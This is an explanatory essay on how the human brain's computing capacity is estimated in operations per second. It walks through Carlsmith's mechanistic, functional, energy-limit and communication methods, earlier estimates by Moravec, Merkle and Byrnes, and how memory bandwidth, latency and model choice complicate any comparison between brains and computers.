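# Operations per second as a measure of the human brain's capacity

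## The claim and the quantities it compares

Operations per second measure how fast a machine computes. Writers on artificial intelligence have long applied this measure to the human brain, mostly to predict when computers would catch up with it. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) rated brains and machines on a single chart by the computing power and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. Moravec suggested that matching overall human behaviour would take about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second.

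A common figure today is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that this is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. For storage, AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* puts the contents of a brain at 10 to 100 terabytes, which would fit on drives costing a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

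Compared with these figures, some human thinking looks oddly slow. A person can recognise about ten images in a second, yet a scientist may need ten years for one idea. Ten years is about 3×10^8 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 operations per second would perform about 3×10^23 operations in that time, though it also uses them for seeing, walking and everything else it does. Perhaps something other than the number of operations limits the scientist. If so, a computer that matched the brain's operations per second and a drive that held everything the brain has stored could both still fall well short of what a brain can do.

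### Rates, totals and stores

An operation is one basic step of a computation, and what counts as basic depends on the machine or model. Someone using a pocket calculator would count adding two numbers as one operation, while the engineer who designed the chip would count a long series of simpler logical steps. The choice is harder for brains because nobody has the design. Carlsmith points out that a brain opens and closes ion channels (tiny gates in the membranes of its cells) far more often than it passes signals between cells, so counting channel events gives a much larger number than counting signals. *the brain and the web* uses its own unit, the "nuop", which is much simpler than an arithmetic operation in a supercomputer, and arrives at about 10^16 nuops per second. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much computer arithmetic it takes to reproduce a nuop.

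The usual unit of comparison is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. Multiplying 3.2×10^5 by 1.5×10^-2 to get 4.8×10^3 is one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs that a system performs each second. The V100, a graphics processor that Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s.

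FLOP is a total number of operations, and FLOP/s is the rate at which they are performed. People use "petaflop" for both 10^15 operations and 10^15 operations per second. The distinction matters because the time a job takes depends on both the total and the rate. By Carlsmith's figures, the image-recognition program ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it to classify pictures took about 10^19 FLOP. A V100 running at full speed would complete the first job in a ten-thousandth of a second and the second in a little over a day.

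The basic biological unit is the neuron, a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. A retinal ganglion cell, for example, carries visual signals from the eye towards the brain. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and produce a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches, and most branches end at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. At a typical synapse, the spike releases chemicals that raise or lower the voltage in the next neuron, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the strength of the synapse, and it changes with experience.

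Many estimates of the brain's computing power count each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one operation. By that convention, a neuron with 1,000 synapses contributes 1,000 operations each time it fires.

Throughput is the number of operations a system completes per second, including those done in parallel. Latency is the time one step takes before a step that depends on it can start. Suppose 1,000 clerks each do one sum a minute. Their throughput is 1,000 sums a minute, but a calculation of sixty sums, each needing the previous answer, takes them an hour, and adding more clerks will not shorten it. The brain has billions of neurons, but they are slow. Nautilus' *Why is the human brain so efficient* gives about one millisecond for the fastest transmission across a synapse, so 1,000 such transmissions in sequence take at least a second, however many other neurons are active.

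Memory capacity is measured in bits or bytes (eight bits to the byte), with no "per second" attached. A V100 holds about 3×10^10 bytes. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between the memory and the units that do the arithmetic. The V100's is about 10^12 bytes per second, so the chip can read through its whole memory in about three hundredths of a second. Memories of the same size can differ in bandwidth, which is why Bangor University's *When will I be able to upload my brain to a computer?* holds that a computer working the way a brain does would have to keep its information in random access memory, a computer's fast working memory, rather than on ordinary hard disks.

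Carlsmith gives estimates in FLOP/s alone and explicitly assumes an idealised computer with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. Without enough of either, some units sit idle, and the machine's nominal FLOP/s overstates the useful work it does.

### The objection in steps

The numbered argument below is an objection to equating these figures with the brain's capacity. It is a reconstruction that combines points usually made separately, and it should not be credited as a whole to any one author.

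1. If throughput were what limits thought, a system with the brain's throughput would reach insights quickly.
2. People, whose brains have that throughput, take years to reach some insights.
3. So something other than throughput limits thought.
4. So a computer that matches the brain's throughput, or a drive that holds the brain's contents, does not thereby match the brain's capacity.

Step 1 assumes that an insight takes far fewer operations than the brain performs in several years. It is easy to overlook that this assumption needs evidence. If a system is limited by its throughput, the time it needs to reach an insight depends on how many operations the insight takes. If a discovery took 3×10^23 operations, a brain doing 10^15 operations per second would need about ten years to make it, and there would be no puzzle. The assumption is about a total number of operations, measured in FLOP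 or another unit, so it can't be established from the brain's rate alone.

Step 2 needs evidence from the history of science about how much of their time scientists spent thinking, and what finally changed when the idea came. The length of a project is not enough, because a scientist who works on a problem for ten years also spends those years teaching, waiting for instruments, and learning what other people already know.

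Step 3 follows without new evidence if the first two steps hold and the estimate of the brain's throughput is roughly right. It does not identify the other limit, which might be latency, a lack of data, or the order in which a person has to learn things.

Step 4 goes beyond steps 1 to 3 in two ways, and each needs its own support. It assumes that a computer with the brain's throughput might lack whatever else the brain depends on. It also introduces the hard drive, although the earlier steps concern only a rate. The conclusion about storage therefore depends on separate evidence about what a brain stores and what a machine would have to do with a copy of it.

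### What it would mean to match a brain

The words "capacity" and "matching" in the last step are vague. People who compare brains with computers may mean that a computer can do the brain's tasks, run at its speed, learn as it learns, or copy one individual.

Most published estimates concern tasks, which Carlsmith defines as specified relations between inputs and outputs. For example, a computer might read a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, produce a review as good as an average referee's. The computer may use any method, and Carlsmith leaves out consciousness and personal identity to the extent that they involve something other than inputs and outputs. A stricter standard would require the computer to do the tasks the way the brain does, but Carlsmith found no principled way to decide how similar the methods must be. Requiring a simulation of every molecule is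 presumably too strict, but a computer that kept only the division of labour between the two hemispheres, and used the most efficient method within each, would hardly seem brain-like.

A program's speed matters as well as its output. A program that took forty years to write a correct review would be useless to an editor, which is why Carlsmith's examples have deadlines, such as an hour for a complex software problem and six hours for a set of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. Even with deadlines, "the brain's speed" is ambiguous. It could mean throughput, latency, or the pace at which a person thinks and acts. That pace is slow, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the speed of thinking at about 10 bits per second or less.

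A system can also perform a task well without having learned it as a person would. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on about five million games against itself. A person would have to play roughly 270 games a day for fifty years to play as many. To match the brain as a learner, a system would have to reach a similar level from a similar amount of experience. The amount of computing it uses per second once trained does not measure this ability.

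Copying one individual is the most demanding of the four in one respect, since the copy must have a particular person's memories and habits, while the other three require only what a generic human brain can do. Such a copy is usually called a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as it would. The idea that a mind could fit on a drive concerns this kind of copy and relies on a wider view of the mind as information. Econlib's *I’m saying that your mind is literally a signal processing* (2012) argues that everything the brain does is information processing, that the mind is the information stored in the brain at a given moment, and that information does not depend on the material that carries it, so it should be possible to copy a mind to another device.

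Even in that argument, the device has to replicate the processes that now occur in the brain, which takes more than storage. BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* similarly distinguishes pasting a brain scan onto a hard drive from making a "dynamic" upload that contains the person's memories and consciousness.

### Enough and needed

Every figure for the brain's operations per second is also ambiguous about whether that much computing is needed or merely enough. The brain is much better evidence that it is enough.

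Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You count the bricks in the only bridge you know of, an old one nearby, and find 100,000. You now know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the minimum you need, because a better design might use half as many. If the old bridge is steel, you can still work out how many bricks would do the same job. But the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear answer until you say what you want to know, and Carlsmith thinks the same of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain".

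A brain can use far more computation than a task needs. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it with a single FLOP. Arithmetic is an unfair test because the brain did not evolve for it, and the gap may be much smaller for other tasks. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, an estimate of the brain's computation would also be a fair guide to the minimum those tasks need. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

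Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough for the task, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it requires more than 10^21. The second estimate is worded as a requirement, but it means that 10^21 FLOP/s is more than 90 percent likely to be enough. Both estimates give probable upper bounds on the minimum needed, but no lower bound.

"Enough" also means that some program, running on a machine of that size with adequate memory and bandwidth, would do what the brain does. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's shorter summary, calls creating such a program "a substantial further challenge". The objection therefore has two possible targets. Saying that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, doesn't imply that every machine with 10^15 FLOP/s can think as well as a person, though calling 10^15 the brain's capacity without that condition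 comes much closer to implying it.

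## How the brain's operations per second are estimated

The brain's operations per second cannot be measured directly, so researchers calculate them from quantities that are easier to measure, such as the number of synapses or the brain's power consumption. Carlsmith sorted these calculations into four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells and signals. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up from the machine's computation to the whole brain. The limit method derives a maximum from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from how much signal traffic the brain can carry.

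### Counting spikes at synapses

Most published estimates multiply the number of synapses by the average number of spikes that reach each synapse per second and by the number of FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse. Carlsmith counted signals between cells because a process inside a cell can affect a person's performance on a task only by changing the signals the cell sends out. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

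| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

At the low end, 10^14 synapses each receive 0.1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 arrivals a second and, at one FLOP each, 10^13 FLOP/s. At the high end, 10^15 synapses each receive one spike a second, which gives 10^15 arrivals a second and, at 100 FLOP each, 10^17 FLOP/s. The FLOP per spike vary by a factor of 100, as much as the other two inputs combined. They are also the hardest input to measure. Anatomists can count synapses in a tissue sample and physiologists can record spikes, but the FLOP per spike depend on which details of a synapse a model can safely omit.

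The synapse count is based on about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Recordings from living animals suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, but Carlsmith gave most weight to an argument from energy when estimating the firing rate. Lennie (2003) calculated that the brain's energy supply could support an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understated the energy spikes use. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may also overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings could miss them.

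Older estimates often used higher firing rates. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same number of synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 spikes a second and got 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith lists nine such estimates, from about 10^12 to 10^17, and finds that they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because all nine count spikes at synapses and would be wrong if that is the wrong thing to count.

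The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers a single addition, of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for details that this omits. At a real synapse, channels open and close over several milliseconds, so the effect of a spike builds up and fades. Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP for that. Synapses are also unreliable, and at some of them a spike triggers a release of chemicals less than a tenth of the time. Carlsmith expected that imitating this randomness would take little computation, since a program can draw random numbers from a simple distribution. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

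A complete model must also compute how the strength of each synapse changes as the brain learns. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, takes about twice as much computation as running the same network without learning. Carlsmith concluded that another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would probably cover learning. This at most doubles the total, which makes no difference when he is rounding to powers of ten. But neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns, and he counted this among the largest uncertainties in the method.

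The choice to count a synapse's operations only when a spike arrives isn't shown in the table, but it affects the estimate more than any of the table's rows. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, even if no spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even at one FLOP per update, the lowest total equals the top of Carlsmith's range. He thought that avoiding the idle updates was an engineering problem, and that the brain's abilities did not depend on them. He also acknowledged that his estimate relied heavily on counting by spikes.

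### Modelling the neuron itself

A model also has to compute whether each neuron fires, given all its inputs. It would typically do this about a thousand times a second for each neuron, while the average synapse receives at most one spike a second. Since the brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, the model would check neurons for firing roughly as often as it would process spikes at synapses.

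The computation required depends on the neuron model. Artificial neural networks often use a unit that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Computing one such unit per neuron every 10 milliseconds takes about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model, a pair of equations that can reproduce many known firing patterns, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was probably more detailed than necessary, and used its figure as his high estimate.

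Simple models have had some success at predicting when neurons fire. A model by Brette and Gerstner (2005) predicted 96 percent of the spikes of a much more detailed model to within two milliseconds. But in many tests of simple models on real neurons, researchers inject current into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, the branching fibres where most synapses are. Dendrites can combine signals in ways other than simple addition, and they produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

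Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason why dendrites might add little computation. A simple model neuron might add 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then apply one nonlinear function, such as a threshold, at 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. In a model with ten dendritic branches, each branch adds 100 of the inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body combines the ten results and applies a final one. The total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, they cannot have more such functions than inputs, so the extra computation in this example can never exceed about eleven times the original. The argument works if the model already counts computation for every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts it only for spikes, and computing 100 or 1,000 extra functions per neuron at every step could multiply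 that estimate by a similar factor.

The strongest evidence for a much higher estimate comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. In a 2020 preprint, they reported that accurately predicting the neuron's output millisecond by millisecond required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed NMDA receptor currents from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The seven-layer network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. One such network for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons would need 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

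Carlsmith did not treat this as strong evidence on its own. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might well do the same job, and they required very precise predictions of both voltage and individual spikes. They were also predicting the behaviour of a model neuron, and nobody knows how faithful such models are. Finally, predicting a system can take more computation than the system itself could usefully perform. It may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane cannot do whatever a supercomputer can. To get around this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task within the network's abilities, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be powerful evidence for the higher figure, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

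Neurons also signal in ways other than spikes at synapses, and any of these could raise the estimate. They release neuropeptides, molecules that drift through the space between cells and affect whole groups of them. Carlsmith expected neuropeptides to add little, because they act slowly and a neuron may have to spike about 400 times to release one packet. Glial cells, which support neurons and may also process information, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

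Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss. They pass current directly from one cell to another, so a model might have to update them at every time step. If each step lasts a millisecond and a chemical synapse receives one spike a second, electrical synapses would require more operations in total than chemical ones unless they were about 1,000 times rarer. Carlsmith guessed that they do not matter much, mainly because neuroscientists treated them as secondary.

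### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method bases its estimate on what a piece of the brain accomplishes, which avoids the question of which biological details matter. Moravec used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He treated that output as the result of detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, a computer needed about 100 calculations per detection. He allowed each fibre ten detections a second because people cannot tell separate images apart at much faster rates. A million fibres times 100 calculations times ten a second gives 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy, which Moravec rounded to 100,000. Multiplying the retina's figure by 100,000 gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain,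 the same as his 100 million MIPS.

Merkle made a similar calculation with different numbers. He assumed that computing the signal on each fibre takes 100 additions, repeated 100 times a second, which gives 10^10 additions per second for the retina. He then multiplied this by the ratio of nerve cells in the brain (10^10 to 10^12) to nerve cells in the retina (10^8), and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain.

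The scaling factor is a weak point in both calculations. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. At Sarpeshkar's weight, the brain would be only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina. Scaling by synapses gives a factor of 10^5 to 10^6. Depending on the factor chosen, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain. Anders Sandberg, who has studied what it would take to emulate a brain, objected that volume is a poor guide because the two tissues differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting neurons would underestimate the brain's capacity.

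Moravec also left out much of what the retina does, such as adapting to changes in light, anticipating where a moving object will be, and suppressing its signals while the eye jumps from one point to another. Later researchers tried to predict the retina's output spikes directly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on recordings from salamander retinas, and Carlsmith calculated that a version covering 2,500 output cells would need about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. For a million cells, that is 10^13 FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure. For a network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate retinas, the total is 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling these two estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

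These higher figures depend heavily on how Carlsmith divided the networks' computation among cells. Most of the salamander network's computation goes into processing the image, and every cell in the network uses the result. Predicting one cell alone takes 2×10^10 FLOP/s, about 2,000 times the computation per cell when 2,500 cells share the processing. Nobody has built either network at the size of a whole retina, so the right way to divide the computation is uncertain. The networks' task was also harder than that of Moravec's programs, because it required reproducing individual cells' responses rather than only finding edges and motion. Carlsmith took the results as weak evidence for requirements above his mechanistic range.

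### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Estimates can also start from image classification, a task done deeper in the brain. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, includes the right answer among its top five guesses about 95 percent of the time, roughly as often as a person does. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, so classifying ten images a second takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires knowing what share of the brain does the same job. If that share were 1 percent, the estimate for the whole brain would be 10^12 FLOP/s, and if it were 0.001 percent, the estimate would be 10^15 FLOP/s.

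That fraction is very hard to estimate, because the visual cortex does much more than classify images. In mice, the same cells in the primary visual cortex respond both to what the animal sees and to how it is moving. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. The image on display accounted for more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons, and in that half the average was about 28 percent. A model built on an image classifier captured 51.6 percent of this image-related part, or about a seventh of those neurons' total variation.

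The comparison with human performance is also loose. People can probably recognise well over 10,000 kinds of object, including particular ones such as their own mug. The accuracy of image classifiers of the time fell sharply on unfamiliar photographs, by 40 to 45 percent on one test set of everyday objects. Carlsmith treated the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that his mechanistic range was not far too low.

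Other writers have scaled up from different abilities. The futurist Ray Kurzweil reached 10^14 calculations per second from a model of how people locate sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Eric Drexler compared the brain with deep-learning systems for vision, speech recognition and translation, and concluded in 2019 that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough to match what the brain does. These figures are closer together than the retina estimates, but they all depend on a similar guess about how much of the brain does the same job as the machine.

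### Energy and signal traffic

The limit method uses physics to estimate the most bits a brain could erase per second. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a fixed value whatever it held before, so that the old value can't be recovered. By Landauer's principle, this takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, about 310 K, the minimum is 1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3×10^-21 joules per bit. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second, so it could make at most 20 / (3×10^-21), or about 7×10^21, erasures per second.

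This is a ceiling because a brain that erased bits any faster would need more power than it gets. The real rate must be lower, since the brain also uses energy for upkeep and no known cell works at the theoretical minimum. In 2016, Sandberg published a slightly higher ceiling of 1.6×10^22 operations per second, using a minimum of 1.3×10^-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that minimum if the base-10 logarithm of 2 is used instead of the natural logarithm, which may explain the difference.

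Converting bit erasures into FLOP requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for each step that a computer would replace with one FLOP. If so, 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. But Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for steps that erase nothing, and a physical process that uses little energy can take a lot of computation to simulate. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating every molecule in a brain in real time would take about 4×10^29 FLOP/s, far above this ceiling. The ceiling is therefore useful only if a computer can do the brain's tasks without copying all its physics. Carlsmith thought the tasks were unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the limit method allows, though he did not consider the method conclusive.

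Merkle used the brain's energy supply differently, by calculating how much energy a nerve impulse uses. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. At each jump the membrane discharges and recharges like a small capacitor. Merkle put its capacitance at 9×10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, so the energy per jump, half the capacitance times the voltage squared, is about 5×10^-15 joules. He assumed that 10 of the brain's 25 watts go to useful computation, which is enough for at most 2×10^15 jumps per second.

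To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That suggests one synapse per millimetre, and so one synapse operation per jump. This is the weakest step, because it infers the spacing from the timing of one visual task rather than from a count of synapses along an axon. Merkle concluded from his three approaches that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

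By Merkle's figures, a jump uses nearly two million times Landauer's minimum energy. Laughlin and colleagues (1998) likewise estimated that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum. If the whole brain is that inefficient, it processes roughly 7×10^13 to 7×10^16 bits per second, well below the ceiling. This makes it harder to believe that the brain does anything close to the 2×10^21 FLOP/s implied by the single-neuron networks, although a bit is not equivalent to a FLOP. If each FLOP erased one bit, a brain running at that rate would reach almost a third of the ceiling.

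The communication method measures how quickly signals can move between the brain's parts. AI Impacts estimated this in traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer follows links in a network. It then converted the estimate to FLOP/s using the typical ratio between the two measures in existing computers, which gave 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. That ratio comes from a small number of machines, and the brain's ratio of communication to arithmetic may be quite different. Carlsmith did not vet this estimate and discussed the method mainly to encourage further work.

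### The case for a lower figure

Counting a system's parts can also greatly overstate what it computes. The V100 graphics processor has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick would give 2×10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. An estimate based on synapses could go wrong in the same way if the brain's useful work happens at a coarser level than individual synapses. There is some evidence that it does. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggested that about ten variables capture the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, perhaps because many unreliable neurons carry the same signal. Carlsmith put this possibility at the top of his list for further investigation.

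Leaving out parts of the brain might reduce the total by a smaller amount. The cerebellum contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, and there are disputed reports of people born without one whose intelligence was only mildly affected. But the cerebellum accounts for only about 10 percent of the brain's mass and less than 10 percent of its energy use, and some skilled tasks, such as surgery, probably depend on it. Carlsmith doubted that leaving out brain regions would reduce the total by even a factor of ten.

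Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He started from Carlsmith's mechanistic calculation, lowered the top of the range for spike arrivals from 10^15 to 10^14 a second, and allowed one FLOP for each. To support that allowance, he cited a model in which dendrites and synapses perform simple logical steps (ANDs and ORs) that should require much less computation than a FLOP, though he suspected that they do other things too.

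Byrnes then proposed dividing by perhaps another 100, which would bring the figure down to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s. He reasoned that running the brain's learning methods directly should take far less computation than simulating the neurons that carry them out, much as multiplying two numbers on a laptop takes less than simulating a pocket calculator that multiplies them. But he said he was giving no justification for the factor of 100, so it should carry much less weight than his other adjustments. The saving also depends on knowing what the brain's learning methods are, which is why Byrnes assumed from the start that someone already knew how to build the system and had spent a few years making it efficient.

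On that assumption, Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that a single high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run such a system at human speed. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was then that an AI would need 3×10^17 FLOP/s to match people, by a lower standard than his. He thought this figure was at least 3,000 times too high. His estimate reinterprets Carlsmith's inputs without adding new measurements of the brain, so it is not an independent check on the higher figure.

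### How Carlsmith weighed the methods

Carlsmith relied mainly on the mechanistic method and less on the functional one. On that basis, he judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. These probabilities are subjective. The 10^15 figure is the middle of his mechanistic range, counting in powers of ten, and also his median estimate for a brain model of the kind the mechanistic method describes. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warned that the experts he interviewed probably leaned towards lower figures than the field as a whole.

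Other groups have made higher estimates, partly because they considered what it would take to emulate a brain, which is a stricter goal than matching its performance on tasks. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, most participants expected to need a level of detail between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that these two levels would require 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, respectively.

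Carlsmith also noticed that some experts start with a simple model that has worked somewhere and want evidence before they add detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before they remove any. A complete working model of even a small nervous system would help show which approach is better. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But by 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions, and a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle.

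## Why one rate describes neither a brain nor a computer

Two machines with the same FLOP/s can differ greatly in what they can do. One may take much longer to fetch numbers from memory, to pass results between its parts, or to finish steps that have to happen in order. Brains and computers differ in all of these ways. For a brain, even the number of operations is uncertain, because it depends on which model of the brain a computer would run.

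### The count depends on the model

A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock ticks. It can also simulate the chip of a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, as the calculator multiplies them. This takes orders of magnitude longer because the laptop has to track the states of thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes likened the second method to simulating the brain's neurons. The number of operations the laptop needs depends on whether its program represents numbers or transistors.

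Byrnes later added an example from emulators, which are programs that let one computer run software written for another. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, had a clock speed of about 3 megahertz (3 million ticks per second). In the 1990s, emulators played its games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs, whose clocks were about 8 times as fast as the console's, although some games needed special patches and the picture did not always match the original exactly. A programmer who later tried to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to make his emulator run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC, whose clock was about 1,000 times as fast. Another emulator simulates every transistor in very old arcade games. In 2011, it could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC available.

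Playing a game on a simplified console emulator shows whether it is good enough, but neuroscientists have no such test for a simplified model of a neuron, and they disagree about what it should contain. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post thought that a model must multiply each incoming spike by the strength of its synapse and add the result to a running total. Byrnes replied with an imaginary neuron whose synapses sit in clusters of ten, where a cluster triggers a spike in its dendrite only if all ten synapses fire together. If such a neuron had 1,000 synapses, a computer could check all 100 clusters with 900 ANDs and combine the results with 99 ORs. The engineer's method would take 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, each of which requires many such logical steps. It would also give wrong answers, because it would add together inputs from distant synapses that cannot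 jointly trigger a dendritic spike. Byrnes acknowledged that real neurons are messier and that nobody knows which complications matter.

The comparison with calculators and consoles may not apply to brains. Engineers design transistors to behave as simple switches, so a programmer can ignore the exact voltages inside them. The brain evolved without any need to keep its computation separate from its chemistry, and details that look like upkeep may affect what it can do. The researcher known as davidad gave Byrnes a brief argument for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, a thousand times Byrnes's own guess. For a brain with 10^14 synapses, that would be 10^17 FLOP/s.

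Simulating a brain in biological detail takes a lot of computation. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Fugaku has performed more than 4×10^17 FLOP/s on a standard test, hundreds of times the common figure for a human brain, but a human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons as the simulation. The researchers wanted to study the biology, not to find the least computation needed to do what a mouse does, so their simulation is not evidence that brains need this much.

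Byrnes thought that if his estimate was 1,000 times too low, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and would make up for it with bigger machines. The FLOP/s of the first machine to match a person would then depend mostly on how well its programmers understood intelligence.

### Fetching numbers from memory

A processor has to fetch numbers before it can do arithmetic on them. A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)* (2024) explains that the chip's arithmetic units set a program's speed when its arithmetic intensity is high, and memory bandwidth sets it when the intensity is low.

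Graphics processors need very high arithmetic intensity to reach their advertised speeds. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI hardware whom Byrnes quotes, noted that graphics processors of about 2022 could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but could fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory. To run at full speed, a program must therefore use each byte it fetches about 1,000 times. A language model (a program that learns from text to generate more of it) can come closer to this by answering many users at once, because it then uses each number it fetches for all of them. A simulation of a single brain cannot share fetches in this way because it has only one stream of thought to process.

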